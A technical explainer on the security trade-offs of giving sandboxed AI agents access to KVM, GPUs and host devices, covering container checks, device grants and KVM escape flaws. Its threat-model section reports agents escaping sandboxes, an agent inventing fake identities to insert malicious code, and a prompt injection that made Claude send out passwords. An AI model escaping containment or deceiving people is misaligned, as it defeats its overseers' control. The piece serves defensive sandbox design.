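# Giving sandboxed AI workloads access to KVM, GPUs and other host devices: the security trade-offs

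## What a sandbox guarantees, and why AI workloads ask for host devices

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software that its operator does not trust. Browsers keep web pages in sandboxes, cloud companies keep their customers' programs in them, and the organisations that build and test AI agents now depend on them too. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a mouse and keyboard, over many steps with little supervision. The sandbox is meant to protect the host from the workload. The host is the underlying machine and the operating system kernel that controls it, and the workload is the agent's code and everything that code starts.

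Many agents need hardware access that an ordinary sandbox does not provide. An agent that operates a phone needs a phone emulator, which needs the processor's virtualisation features. An agent that trains a model needs a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. To meet these needs, the operator gives the sandbox access to some of the host's hardware and to the privileged software that drives it. Each grant of access enlarges the attack surface, which is the privileged code and hardware that an untrusted program can reach and might exploit.

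### How Linux confines a container

Sandboxing usually starts with a container. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, maintains Inspect, an open-source testing framework. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) offers Docker containers as the easy way to start and virtual machines for high-risk tests.

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which Linux gives a restricted view of the system. When a program in the container opens a file or a network connection, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The host's kernel handles that request because the container doesn't run a separate operating system. Several separate mechanisms in that kernel enforce the restrictions.

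Namespaces limit what a process can see. A process in one container cannot see or affect the processes in another, and each container has its own network stack. The original set of namespaces was complete by July 2008, so the code is mature. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container may use. They stop a runaway program from using up resources that other containers need, but they don't keep one container out of another's data.

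On a traditional Unix system, the root user may do anything. Linux splits that power into separate privileges called capabilities, and Docker starts each container with a short list of them. An operator can therefore stop a container from mounting filesystems, creating device nodes or loading code into the kernel, even when the process runs as root inside the container. A filter called seccomp checks each system call against a list before the kernel acts on it. A security module, usually AppArmor or SELinux, enforces the administrator's rules about which files and other objects a process may access, whichever user it runs as.

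These layers overlap, so an attacker who defeats one often still faces another. But they are all parts of one kernel, which O'Reilly's *Docker security* describes as a single point of failure. If a permitted system call has a flaw that lets the caller overwrite kernel memory, the caller can alter the kernel's records of namespaces, capabilities and limits, and so remove all these restrictions at once. Gaining control outside the sandbox in this way is called an escape. The privileged tools around the kernel can fail too. In 2019 researchers disclosed a flaw in runc, the small program that starts containers. Red Hat warned that malicious code in one container could use the flaw to compromise the host and the hundreds or thousands of other containers on it.

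The history of Linux user namespaces bears directly on device grants. Linux developers allowed unprivileged users to create these namespaces, inside which a user counts as root. This exposed existing kernel code to ordinary programs by letting them make system calls previously reserved for the real root, such as the one that mounts filesystems. Docker's partial list of the resulting vulnerabilities has fourteen numbered entries from 2013 to 2016, and the company expects that unreported bugs far outnumber them. Docker's default settings blocked the listed flaws, but only for containers without extra capabilities.

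### How a virtual machine differs

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so the workload's system calls go to that guest kernel instead of the host's. A workload that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of only the guest. To escape to the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine.

On a Linux host, that software has two parts. KVM, which is part of the kernel, uses the processor's virtualisation features to run the guest's instructions directly, and takes over when the guest tries to do something it may not do on its own. A virtual machine monitor such as QEMU, an ordinary user program, supplies the virtual disk, network card and screen. Both parts contain bugs, but a guest can reach far less of the host's kernel through them than a container can through several hundred system calls. Virtual machines now have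 low enough overhead for everyday use. For example, Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each coding agent in a microVM, a virtual machine with few emulated devices that starts quickly.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses both kinds of sandbox. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), code that Claude runs for the claude.ai website runs in a gVisor container, where a kernel written as an ordinary program handles system calls instead of passing them to the host. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on the user's own computer, first ran inside a full virtual machine, and the code it executes still runs there. Two of that machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent became root inside the machine.

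A good way to judge any sandbox is to assume that the workload has become root and check which protections remain. The assumption is plausible. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for Inspect, tells users not to rely on a non-root account to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may get root in its container.

### Device nodes and ioctls

Linux presents most hardware, and some kernel services, as special files called device nodes in the /dev directory. A program uses a device node to reach a particular driver in the kernel; the node itself stores no data. The node for KVM is /dev/kvm, and a GPU has one or more nodes.

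When a program opens the node, the kernel checks the program's permissions. The program can then read and write to the node as it would to any file, but this suits few devices. A GPU, for example, has to accept commands such as "reserve this much memory" or "run this program". Linux programs send such commands through a general-purpose system call, ioctl. The program passes ioctl the open device, a number that identifies the command and, usually, the address of a block of data with the details. The driver looks up the number, copies in the data and acts on it. Each driver defines its own commands, so ioctl is in effect thousands of different system calls.

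This makes device access hard to control with the container's ordinary defences. A system-call filter can allow or refuse an ioctl by its command number, but it cannot follow the address to check the data for harmful malformed fields. The driver must check every field itself, with the full privileges of the host's kernel. A mistake in those checks is therefore a flaw in the kernel, the one component on which the whole container depends. Some devices add a further risk because their hardware can read and write the machine's memory without going through the processor.

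### What to assume about the workload

A threat model is the set of assumptions a defender makes about the attacker. For an AI workload, the safe assumptions are that it runs arbitrary code, that an outsider may have manipulated it, that it may pursue goals nobody set, and that it can attempt an attack many times. The operator and the host's administrators are trusted.

A sandbox should be designed to withstand hostile code, even though most agents are harmless most of the time. A 2026 lecture at UT Austin gives the example of a teacher who runs students' homework on a laptop. Most submissions are merely buggy, but the design has to withstand the hostile one. The lecture applies the same threat model to an agent that runs an unfamiliar project's build or tests.

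Attackers usually manipulate an agent through prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent will read. They can also go through the user. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher posing as a colleague gave an employee a prompt that told Claude to send out stored passwords for a cloud service. The employee pasted it in, and Claude sent the passwords in 24 of 25 repeats.

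There are now real examples of AI models pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. While trying to solve the exercise, one agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to get it approved, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

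Repeated attempts matter because some defences work only most of the time. Anthropic reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this is about 10%, the same order as the measured rate. A kernel boundary is somewhat different, because a flaw in it either exists or doesn't. Repeated attempts let the workload search more widely for a flaw, and a larger attack surface gives it more places to look. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) found that frontier models can reliably exploit common container misconfigurations when prompted to, and succeed more often when given more computation.

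AISI's guidance sorts the defences along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model may call and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to or compromising the machine it runs on. Network isolation controls what it can contact, including the internet. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another, and the two best-known incidents of 2026 were failures of network isolation. In the AISI case, the evaluators had deliberately left internet access on, and no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in the other incident, OpenAI's models got from a test sandbox to the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally.

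Host isolation still needs attention despite this record. AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

Device grants belong to the host axis. A container with no network connection can still attack the host's kernel through a device node, and automatic checks may not catch the problem. Inspect's default Docker configuration cuts off the network, and Inspect blocks sharing that would give the agent write access to host directories. But AISI warns that these checks cover only shared directories, and that host devices or privileged containers "can still give an agent access to the host".

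### Which workloads need devices

The largest demand comes from tests of agents that use a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. OSWorld is the best known. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 361 tasks, and the model receives instructions and an Ubuntu virtual machine for each one. Anyone without a suitable physical machine can run OSWorld under Docker, and the start-up command on the project's *Docker* instructions page passes in /dev/kvm and adds the NET_ADMIN capability.

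The container is mainly packaging. Daytona, a company that sells sandboxes, explains that QEMU boots the desktop inside the container and the agent works through a small server in that virtual machine. OSWorld recommends KVM for speed, because without it QEMU has to emulate the processor in software. NET_ADMIN permits changes to network interfaces, routes and firewall rules. According to Docker's documentation, an ordinary container should never need such commands unless it acts as a router, which is roughly what a container with a virtual machine inside has to do. The capability also increases the risk to the host, because it exposes networking code in the shared kernel that ordinary processes cannot call.

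Other projects use the same design. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains computer-using agents, runs QEMU and KVM inside Docker containers and gives security as a reason, because agents execute arbitrary code and the virtual machine keeps them off the host's kernel. *MacAgentBench* (2026) boots macOS this way, running up to seven copies at a time on a host with 64 GB of memory, and discards each copy's changes after every task. Cua's *QEMU Container*, a commercial offering, supports Windows, Linux and Android and lists access to /dev/kvm as a requirement. In all of these, the agent's commands run in the guest and QEMU, in the container around it, has access to /dev/kvm, so an agent would have to break out of the guest before it could use the device itself.

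Some desktop tests don't need access to KVM. Daytona runs OSWorld's guest server directly in its own sandbox, with no virtual machine inside. Cua also sells a Linux desktop in a plain container, and uses QEMU for customers who want another operating system, stronger isolation or direct use of a GPU. Both companies have a product to sell, but they are right that a Linux desktop can run without KVM. Windows still needs a virtual machine to run in a Linux container.

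Phone workloads leave less choice about host devices. Google (2020) states that its containers for the Android emulator require KVM, either on a physical machine or on a virtual one that supports nested virtualisation, meaning a virtual machine inside another. The Docker instructions for AndroidWorld, a Google Research benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps, use the option `--privileged` (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *AndroidWorld*). This option gives the container every capability and all the host's devices, although the emulator needs only one device. The project labels its Docker support experimental. Newer benchmarks combine desktops and phones. *OS-Omni* (2026) runs desktops in virtual machines and phones in emulators or simulators, with several guests in parallel on one host.

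Some agents have to start virtual machines themselves, for example to test a change to the Linux kernel or to develop software for microVMs. The untrusted code then opens /dev/kvm directly, with no guest in between, so the exposure is greater than in OSWorld's arrangement, even though the command-line option is the same. An agent that only needs to start containers does not need access to /dev/kvm. In Docker's microVM product, for example, the agent uses a Docker service that exists only inside its own virtual machine, according to the University of Cambridge's guidance for staff.

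AI workloads also use GPUs for two purposes, to run the model that drives an agent and to run programs the agent writes. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, used rented cloud machines with GPUs to run open models. For closed models, it called the developers' servers and needed no GPU of its own. The software using the GPU in that set-up is a known program that the operator chose. But when an agent is told to train a neural network or write faster code for a GPU, its own programs send commands to the GPU's driver.

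## How a device is handed to a container

To open /dev/kvm, a program in a container must pass several checks in the host's kernel. Granting access to the device relaxes some of these checks and leaves the rest in place, so two commands that both make KVM work can leave very different amounts of protection.

### The checks on one attempt

The program makes the openat system call with the path /dev/kvm. Before carrying out the call, the kernel runs the container's seccomp filter. Default filters allow openat because almost every program has to open files.

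The kernel then looks for the path in the container's own filesystem. A container has a private /dev directory with a few harmless nodes such as /dev/null. It has no /dev/kvm, so the attempt normally fails here with "No such file or directory". This barrier is weak because root in a container can often create the missing node with the mknod call. A device node holds little more than a type, a major number that usually identifies the driver, and a minor number that identifies the device. The default filter in containerd, a widely used program for running containers, allows mknod.

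If the node exists, the Linux kernel function `inode_permission` makes three further checks. It first checks the ordinary file permissions: the node's owner, group and mode, and any access list attached to it. Mode 0600 gives read and write access to the owner only, 0660 to the owner and group, and 0666 to everyone. A process with the capability CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE passes this check whatever the mode, and Docker gives root in a container that capability by default. The override works only if the process's user namespace includes the file's owner and group, so the mode still restricts a container whose root user is an ordinary user on the host.

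The device control group is the next check, and it determines which devices the container may access. According to the Linux kernel's *cgroup v2* documentation, the kernel runs a small program at each access attempt and passes it the device's type and numbers and the kind of access (read, write or mknod). If the program returns zero, the attempt fails with "Operation not permitted". CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE does not bypass this check, so the check is the main reason that a device node made inside the container is useless. However, it has no information about the ioctls that a process will send after opening a device.

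The security module performs the last check. SELinux compares the label on the process with the label on the device node, while AppArmor checks the node's path against the container's profile. If the module allows access, the driver opens the device.

After opening the device, the program sends ioctls, and the kernel doesn't repeat the mode and control-group checks. The seccomp filter runs on every ioctl, but containerd's default filter allows the call with any arguments, though it restricts the arguments of a few other calls. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls, and ioctl isn't on Docker's list of significant blocked calls. Some drivers require a capability for certain commands, but each driver has to enforce that itself. A default configuration therefore limits who may open /dev/kvm but does very little to limit what they do with it afterwards.

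### One device or all of them

Docker's `--device` option relaxes two checks by creating the named node inside the container and adding the device to the control group's list of allowed devices. It doesn't change the seccomp filter, the security module or the container's short list of capabilities. By default, the container can read and write the device and create device nodes for it with `mknod`. A suffix on the option can remove any of these permissions, and a program that only runs virtual machines doesn't need `mknod`.

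The rule in the control group identifies a device by its numbers. If a disk is removed, the kernel may later assign its numbers to another disk. Docker warns against giving an untrusted container a disk that may be removed, because the option "cannot be safely used with ephemeral devices".

Docker has a looser option, `--device-cgroup-rule`, for devices that appear after the container has started. Its documentation gives an example that allows every minor number under one major number, after which someone creates the device nodes inside the container as needed. A wildcard rule like this would be a poor choice for KVM, because /dev/kvm shares major number 10 with many unrelated devices. The rule would also allow access to those devices, including the ones for user-space filesystems and virtual network interfaces.

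According to Docker, the `--privileged` option enables all capabilities, turns off the default seccomp and AppArmor profiles and the SELinux label, grants access to all host devices, and makes the /sys directory and the control-group files writable. It also overrides any narrower permissions set with `--device`. Docker's documentation states that such a container "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host. This doesn't require a kernel flaw, because the host's disks are among the devices, so root in the container can read and change the host's files directly.

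A bind mount makes a file from the host appear in the container. It doesn't change the control group's list of allowed devices, so opening a bind-mounted device node still fails. According to Packt's *Accessing the host device inside a container*, users had to combine a bind mount with privileged mode before Docker 1.2 introduced `--device`. That combination is still tempting when opening a bind-mounted /dev/kvm fails with "Operation not permitted", but `--privileged` fixes the error by removing every other check as well.

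| Grant | Node in the container | Device control group | Security module | System-call filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind mount alone | Adds one | Still refuses | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Docker `--device` | Adds one | Allows one device | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Docker `--device-cgroup-rule` | Adds none | Allows a chosen range | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Kubernetes device plugin | Adds those the plugin lists | Allows those devices | Unchanged | Unchanged |
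| Docker `--privileged` | Adds all | Allows all | Off | Off |

None of these grants changes the node's mode on the host, though privileged mode gives root every capability, including the one that overrides it.

Adding a capability can also loosen the system-call filter, because containerd builds its default filter from the container's capabilities. CAP_SYS_ADMIN, for example, allows the system calls for mounting filesystems and loading small programs into the kernel, and CAP_SYS_MODULE allows those for loading kernel modules. The NET_ADMIN capability in OSWorld's start-up command allows no additional system calls, but it lets the container do more with the calls it already had.

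### Device plugins and KubeVirt

Large fleets of sandboxes often run on Kubernetes, which distributes containers over a cluster of machines. Its smallest unit is the pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. A pod can mount /dev/kvm from the host, but this host-path mount has the same defect as Docker's bind mount, so operators are again tempted to make the pod privileged.

Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* describes a device plugin as a program on each machine that registers with the kubelet, the local Kubernetes agent, and sends it a list of devices. Kubernetes then advertises how many the machine has, and a pod requests one by name, much as it requests memory. When the pod starts, the kubelet calls the plugin, which returns the device nodes, mounts and environment variables the container needs. The kubelet passes these to the program that creates the container, and that program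 makes the device node and the matching control-group rule.

The workload can stay unprivileged, but the plugin needs privileges because it has to write to a protected directory on the host. This gives the privilege to a component the operator chose instead of to untrusted code. The operator still has to be careful with the plugin, because its reply can include host directories as well as device nodes. GPU set-up is more complicated and may run extra programs on the host, and flaws in NVIDIA's set-up software have allowed containers to escape.

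KubeVirt, an extension that runs virtual machines inside Kubernetes pods, hands out /dev/kvm in this way. Dubois and Bachmann (2023), two security engineers at Google, reviewed its design. Each virtual machine has a pod called virt-launcher, which runs QEMU. KubeVirt treats this pod as untrusted in its threat model and gives it no special privileges. A separate, trusted component called virt-handler does the privileged work on each host. The launcher pod gets /dev/kvm by requesting it from the plugin.

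KubeVirt then adds its own restrictions. According to Youngju Kim's published walkthrough of the project's code, it limits each virtual machine's control group to the devices that machine needs, matches SELinux labels, and calls a privileged helper to create network devices so that the launcher doesn't have to. It also installs its own seccomp profile, which is slightly looser than the base profile because moving a running virtual machine to another host can require userfaultfd, a system call that Docker blocks by default.

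Dubois and Bachmann found that the plugin framework had no authorisation step, so any pod on a suitable machine could request and get /dev/kvm, even if the pod did not belong to KubeVirt. They were not very worried, because KVM keeps each process's virtual machines separate and they considered the commands available through the node safe. They were more concerned about /dev/sev, the node for AMD's encrypted virtual machines. A colleague had found that it leaked kernel memory, and KubeVirt stopped offering it. They advised restricting which pods may use devices through the admission policies that Kubernetes applies before it accepts a pod.

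Januscape, a flaw in KVM's support for nested virtualisation that became public in July 2026, makes earlier confidence in the safety of /dev/kvm look misplaced. eSecurity Planet's *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* reports that an ordinary local user may be able to exploit the flaw to become root on systems where everyone can write to /dev/kvm. A pod that can request /dev/kvm from a device plugin on an unpatched host is in a similar position to that user.

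### How convenience widens a grant

People who run virtual machines in containers usually pass in more than one device node. *Running QEMU/KVM Virtual Machines in Unprivileged LXD Containers*, a guide by dshcherb, lists /dev/kvm, a node for virtual network interfaces, and three vhost nodes. Vhost, which the guide presents as a performance feature, speeds up a guest's network and disk traffic by moving part of the device emulation from QEMU into the host's kernel. Leaving out the vhost nodes makes this traffic somewhat slower but exposes three fewer kernel interfaces to the container.

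Podman, an alternative to Docker, can run rootless, meaning that an ordinary user starts the container without special rights on the host. According to *device.md*, part of Podman's manual, a rootless container receives a device by bind mount, and the device node keeps its SELinux label from the host, so SELinux may refuse access. The manual's remedy is to turn on `container_use_devices`, a setting that allows containers to use all device labels. It applies to every container on the host, including those that don't need a device.

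An administrator can make this choice unknowingly by installing a software package. Kata Containers, which people install for stronger isolation, runs each pod in its own small virtual machine. According to Red Hat's *Security regression with respect to SELinux*, a bug report on its OpenShift sandboxed containers product, the script that installed the Kata package in version 1.11.1 switched on `container_use_devices` so that QEMU could reach /dev/sev. This also lifted the restriction for every other container on the machine, Kata or not. The requested fix is a rule that covers only QEMU and /dev/sev, and the report lists the bug as unresolved.

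The report's further claim that arbitrary containers gain access to arbitrary host devices is too strong for a normally configured container, which still lacks the device nodes and whose control group still blocks access to those devices. But the host has lost a second line of defence. SELinux will no longer block access if an operator later writes too broad a device rule or a flaw lets a container change its control group.

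Kata attaches the host's disks to the guest virtual machine when a container is privileged, unless the operator disables this behaviour. The workload still has a separate kernel, but it can reach the host's data without escaping the virtual machine. Adding `--privileged` may therefore remove much of the protection the operator expects the virtual machine to provide.

### Who may open /dev/kvm by default

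Linux distributions set different modes on /dev/kvm. The kernel creates the node with mode 0600. According to a commit message from systemd, the software that sets up devices on most distributions, Debian changed this to 0660, with a group named kvm, and Fedora changed it to 0666. The systemd developers considered both reasonable, since 0660 limits exposure to bugs in KVM and 0666 lets virtualisation tools work for ordinary users without further set-up. They chose 0660 as "the (slightly) more secure option".

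Yan (2017), in *drop udev rule for KERNEL=="kvm"*, noted that a coming version of systemd would switch /dev/kvm to mode 0666, which lets every user read and write it. In late 2025 Ross (2025), a developer of the Spectrum operating system, still wrote in *host/rootfs* that everyone should have this access. The rule in CentOS's *80-kvm.rules* also sets 0666, and eSecurity Planet gives Red Hat Enterprise Linux as a current example of a system where everyone may write to the node. Ubuntu kept the stricter setting, which allows only root and members of the kvm group to write to it, according to Arnold (2026) in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*.

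The difference between 0660 and 0666 has a limited effect on containers. A mode of 0666 on the host doesn't put the node in any container, and root in a standard Docker container can ignore the mode. The looser default matters when an agent runs as a non-root user in a container that has the node, because the agent can open the device without the operator adding it to the right group, as 0660 would require. It also matters for rootless containers, because any user who can open /dev/kvm can try to pass it to a container without asking the administrator.

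In advice on Januscape published by Ubuntu, Arnold goes further and tells administrators not to worry about unprivileged containers, on the grounds that they lack the permissions to run virtual machines through KVM. This is true of a container with default settings, which has no KVM device node and whose control group would block access even if it had one. It is no longer true once someone passes the device in.

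The LXD guide is a direct counterexample. LXD is a container manager from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and it calls a container unprivileged if the container's root user maps to an ordinary user on the host. In the guide, LXD loads the kernel modules and creates the device nodes in advance, after which dshcherb found "no barriers to running accelerated virtual machines in containers". KubeVirt's launcher pods and OSWorld's Docker container are unprivileged in the more common sense that they run without privileged mode, and they routinely start KVM machines.

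EGI's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for European research computing centres, gives the opposite advice to Ubuntu's. It calls for urgent action on hosts that give access to unprivileged users, including container hosts, notebook servers and machines that run automated software tests. That warning is too broad for hosts whose containers have no devices, but it is better guidance than Ubuntu's for hosts that run phone emulators or desktop agents, because their operators have usually granted /dev/kvm on purpose.

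## What a program can do with /dev/kvm

A program that has /dev/kvm open can create virtual machines and run any code inside them. This access does not let it read the host's memory or change the host's settings, but that limit holds only if a large amount of kernel code works correctly. The size of the risk depends mostly on whether the operator trusts the program.

### Building and running a virtual machine

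A program controls KVM by issuing ioctls on file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to things it has open. According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*, the program first opens /dev/kvm to get a descriptor for KVM as a whole. The KVM_CREATE_VM ioctl then returns another descriptor for a new virtual machine, which has no memory or processors.

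The program next allocates a block of ordinary memory and uses the command KVM_SET_USER_MEMORY_REGION to give KVM the block's address in the program, its size, and the address where it should appear in the guest. This mapping is called a memory slot. The program then copies the guest's code into the block. The code can be a complete operating system kernel or just a few instructions.

KVM_CREATE_VCPU adds a virtual processor and returns a descriptor for it. The program uses that descriptor to set the processor's registers, including the one that holds the address of the first instruction. It also uses the descriptor to map kvm_run, a small structure it shares with the kernel to exchange messages about the guest.

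KVM_RUN starts the guest, which runs until it attempts something KVM has to handle. This interruption is called an exit. KVM handles many exits itself and resumes the guest. When it can't, KVM_RUN returns to the program, and the kvm_run structure contains the reason. For a write to a device port, for example, the structure also holds the port number and the data. The program does whatever the device would have done and calls KVM_RUN again.

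zserge, in *KVM host in a few lines of code*, shows this loop with a guest that counts upwards and writes each number to a port. Every write ends a KVM_RUN call, and the program prints the number and resumes the guest. QEMU runs the same kind of loop, with an emulated disk, network card or screen where zserge has a print statement.

A virtual machine can keep running after the program loses access to the device node, because the kernel frees the machine only when every process holding its file descriptor has closed it. Removing /dev/kvm from a running container therefore prevents programs from opening it again but doesn't stop existing virtual machines. To cut off access completely, the operator has to end the processes that are using the device.

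### Second-level address translation

Ordinary programs use virtual addresses. The processor converts each one to a physical address using page tables, which the kernel maintains. A guest kernel also maintains page tables, but if it could put real physical addresses in them, it could map any page of the host's memory.

Processors with virtualisation features solve this by using a second set of tables, which Intel calls EPT and AMD calls NPT. The guest's tables convert a guest virtual address to a guest physical address, and KVM's tables convert that to a host physical address. The guest can write anything to its own tables but can't write to KVM's, which are in the host kernel's memory.

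KVM fills its tables from the memory slots. Suppose a slot of *S* bytes starts at guest physical address *G* and corresponds to address *U* in the program. A guest physical address *g* is in the slot if *G* ≤ *g* < *G* + *S*, and it corresponds to the program's address *U* + (*g* − *G*). The host's ordinary page tables for that program determine the physical page. If the only slot is 512 MiB long and starts at guest address zero, a guest access at 100 MiB goes to the program's memory 100 MiB past *U*. An access at 600 MiB matches no slot, so KVM treats it as an attempt to use a device.

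A guest can reach only memory that the program can already reach. KVM requires the whole memory slot to refer to memory that the program can address, which rules out the host kernel's memory and the private memory of other processes. According to *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, in the kernel documentation, files or device memory may also back a slot. A program that already has part of a device's memory mapped may therefore be able to share it with its guest.

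The same document lists the requirement that "the guest must not be able to touch host memory not assigned to it". The hardware enforces whatever KVM's tables contain, so this holds only while the tables are correct. Keeping them correct is difficult because the host may swap a page to disk or move it at any time. KVM must then find and remove every entry that refers to the old page before the host uses the page for something else. If KVM misses one, the guest keeps access to memory that now belongs to another program or to the kernel. Nested virtualisation makes this harder because it needs three translations and the hardware supports only two.

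### What the device exposes

The program can send KVM commands that set registers, inject interrupts, adjust clocks and create emulated devices inside the kernel. The documentation numbers these commands up to 143, although some exist on only one type of processor and others serve optional features.

Most programs need far fewer commands. gVisor's *package kvm* defines a short list, mostly the basic commands for creating a virtual machine, setting its memory and registers, and running it. An operator who knows which monitor will run could write a seccomp filter that allows only the commands that monitor uses. But an agent that develops its own virtual machine software may need commands the operator did not anticipate.

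Filtering commands also leaves the host's exit-handling code exposed, because the program controls a whole guest. It can write the guest's memory and set its registers, so it can run its own code in the guest's kernel mode with no guest operating system to restrict it. That code can cause any kind of exit. The host kernel code that handles these exits includes the page-fault handler, the emulated interrupt controllers, and an emulator that KVM uses when it has to interpret a guest instruction.

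If the host permits nested virtualisation, the guest can also use the processor's virtualisation instructions, which KVM has to emulate. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, notes that KVM enables nesting by default on Intel and AMD processors, though the administrator or the monitor can turn it off. A workload that acts as its own monitor can leave nesting on, so only the administrator's setting restricts the workload.

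A workload can sometimes get a virtual machine without access to /dev/kvm. Arnold points out, in advice on the Januscape flaw that lets some local users gain root, that services such as libvirt, LXD and Multipass may create virtual machines on a user's behalf. A container that can use such a service cannot send KVM commands of its own choosing, but if the service lets it supply the guest's kernel, it can still attack everything a hostile guest can reach. An operator who withholds /dev/kvm should also check for these services.

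### Who holds the device

Much of the software that opens /dev/kvm uses it to strengthen a sandbox. For example, Firecracker, Amazon's open-source monitor for microVMs, opens the device and starts a guest to run the workload. The operator uses Firecracker to set how many virtual processors and which devices the guest has. The workload cannot send KVM a command unless it first takes control of Firecracker.

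gVisor uses the device differently. Its user-space kernel, called the Sentry, is written in the memory-safe language Go and, as gVisor explains, makes only limited system calls to the host. It can work without KVM, and does so by default. On the optional KVM platform, according to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, the Sentry acts as both the guest's operating system and the virtual machine monitor, and there is no emulated hardware.

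Most of the Sentry's code is written as if it runs in an ordinary Linux process. In the mailing-list thread *How gvisor trap to syscall handler in kvm platform ?*, a developer says that the Sentry makes host system calls for purposes such as reaching external files, and that a small part of its code deals with KVM. The Sentry runs in the guest's kernel mode and the workload runs under it as an application, so the workload would normally have to compromise the Sentry before it could attack KVM with guest kernel privilege. gVisor's *Changing Platforms* tells administrators to give the user who runs gVisor access to /dev/kvm, but the workload itself does not need that access.

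By contrast, an agent that receives /dev/kvm in its own container can still make every system call the container allows, and it can also send KVM commands and control a guest. The table below compares what a workload can reach before it exploits a vulnerability.

| Where the workload runs | Host system calls | KVM commands | KVM code that a guest can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container without /dev/kvm | Those the container's filter allows | None | None |
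| Guest under a trusted monitor | None directly | None directly | What the monitor's configuration exposes |
| gVisor on its KVM platform | None directly; the Sentry makes a limited set | None directly | Little, because the Sentry occupies guest kernel mode |
| Container with /dev/kvm | Those the container's filter allows | Nearly all | Whatever the host's settings permit |

A container with /dev/kvm exposes the host to the risks of both an ordinary container and a virtual machine. Virtualisation protects the host only from code that has to stay inside the guest. An agent with access to the device can run risky programs in a guest to protect its own files, but nothing forces the agent itself to run in one. It is therefore wrong to describe such a sandbox as "KVM-isolated". It provides less protection against flaws in the host's kernel than the same container without the device.

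Some tasks justify access to /dev/kvm. For example, an agent that tests changes to a virtual machine monitor needs to run one to do its job properly. The operator can put that agent's container inside a virtual machine, so that the agent opens a guest kernel's /dev/kvm instead of the host's. This restores a boundary around the agent, but it requires nested virtualisation unless slow software emulation is acceptable.

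### Flaws in QEMU and flaws in KVM

A workload confined by a monitor can try to escape through either the monitor or KVM. When Wilhelm reviewed the public record in 2021, most disclosed vulnerabilities and all public exploits affected QEMU. This is partly because KVM leaves nearly all device emulation to the monitor and keeps only a few performance-sensitive, interrupt-related devices in the kernel, so QEMU contains much more of the complicated code that a guest can reach.

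An attacker who exploits QEMU gains control of one user process with the permissions of an ordinary user or a container. The operator can restrict that process further with seccomp, SELinux and a separate user account. To control the host, the attacker usually needs another flaw or a careless setting. An attacker who can run code through a flaw in KVM, however, already controls the host's kernel. Wilhelm notes that KVM has no comparable sandbox.

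Rewriting the monitor addresses only some of this. Firecracker and crosvm, Google's monitor for ChromeOS, are written in Rust, which prevents most of the memory errors found in older monitors written in C. Wilhelm considers that a large improvement, and it is a good reason to prefer such a monitor for untrusted agents. But both still depend on the host's KVM code. An exploit that relies only on KVM bugs may work against a cloud company's private monitor even if the attacker has never seen that monitor's source code.

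A confined workload can also gain access to /dev/kvm by exploiting a flaw in QEMU. In OSWorld's Docker arrangement, an agent that takes over QEMU controls a process that already has KVM open. It can then create guests configured to suit an attack, and try the other system calls available in the container. These attacks are easier if the container has extra capabilities. It is sensible for KubeVirt to treat the pod that runs QEMU as untrusted, because QEMU may be compromised.

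### ITScape

Wilhelm described a flaw in KVM's nesting code for AMD processors and believed it was the first public account of a KVM escape that didn't rely on a flaw in the monitor. Hyunwoo Kim disclosed three more between June and August 2026. The two that affect Intel and AMD hosts, Januscape and Zapscape, also involve nesting. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Zapscape threatens hosts that expose nested virtualisation to untrusted guests.

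ITScape, the first of the three flaws in Hyunwoo Kim's *The KVM Escape Trilogy*, is good evidence against that conclusion. It affects 64-bit Arm hosts and does not involve nesting. Kim traces it to KVM's emulation of the Interrupt Translation Service, the hardware that directs interrupts from devices to the right processor. KVM emulates the service in the kernel, so an attacker who exploits the flaw gains the kernel's privileges without relying on QEMU.

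VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, an advisory from a hosting software company, describes the flaw as a use-after-free, in which KVM miscounted the references to an object and could free it while other code was still using it. With precise timing, an attacker could make the kernel use the freed memory and eventually run code as root on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-46316* (2026), a vulnerability database entry published on 9 June, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

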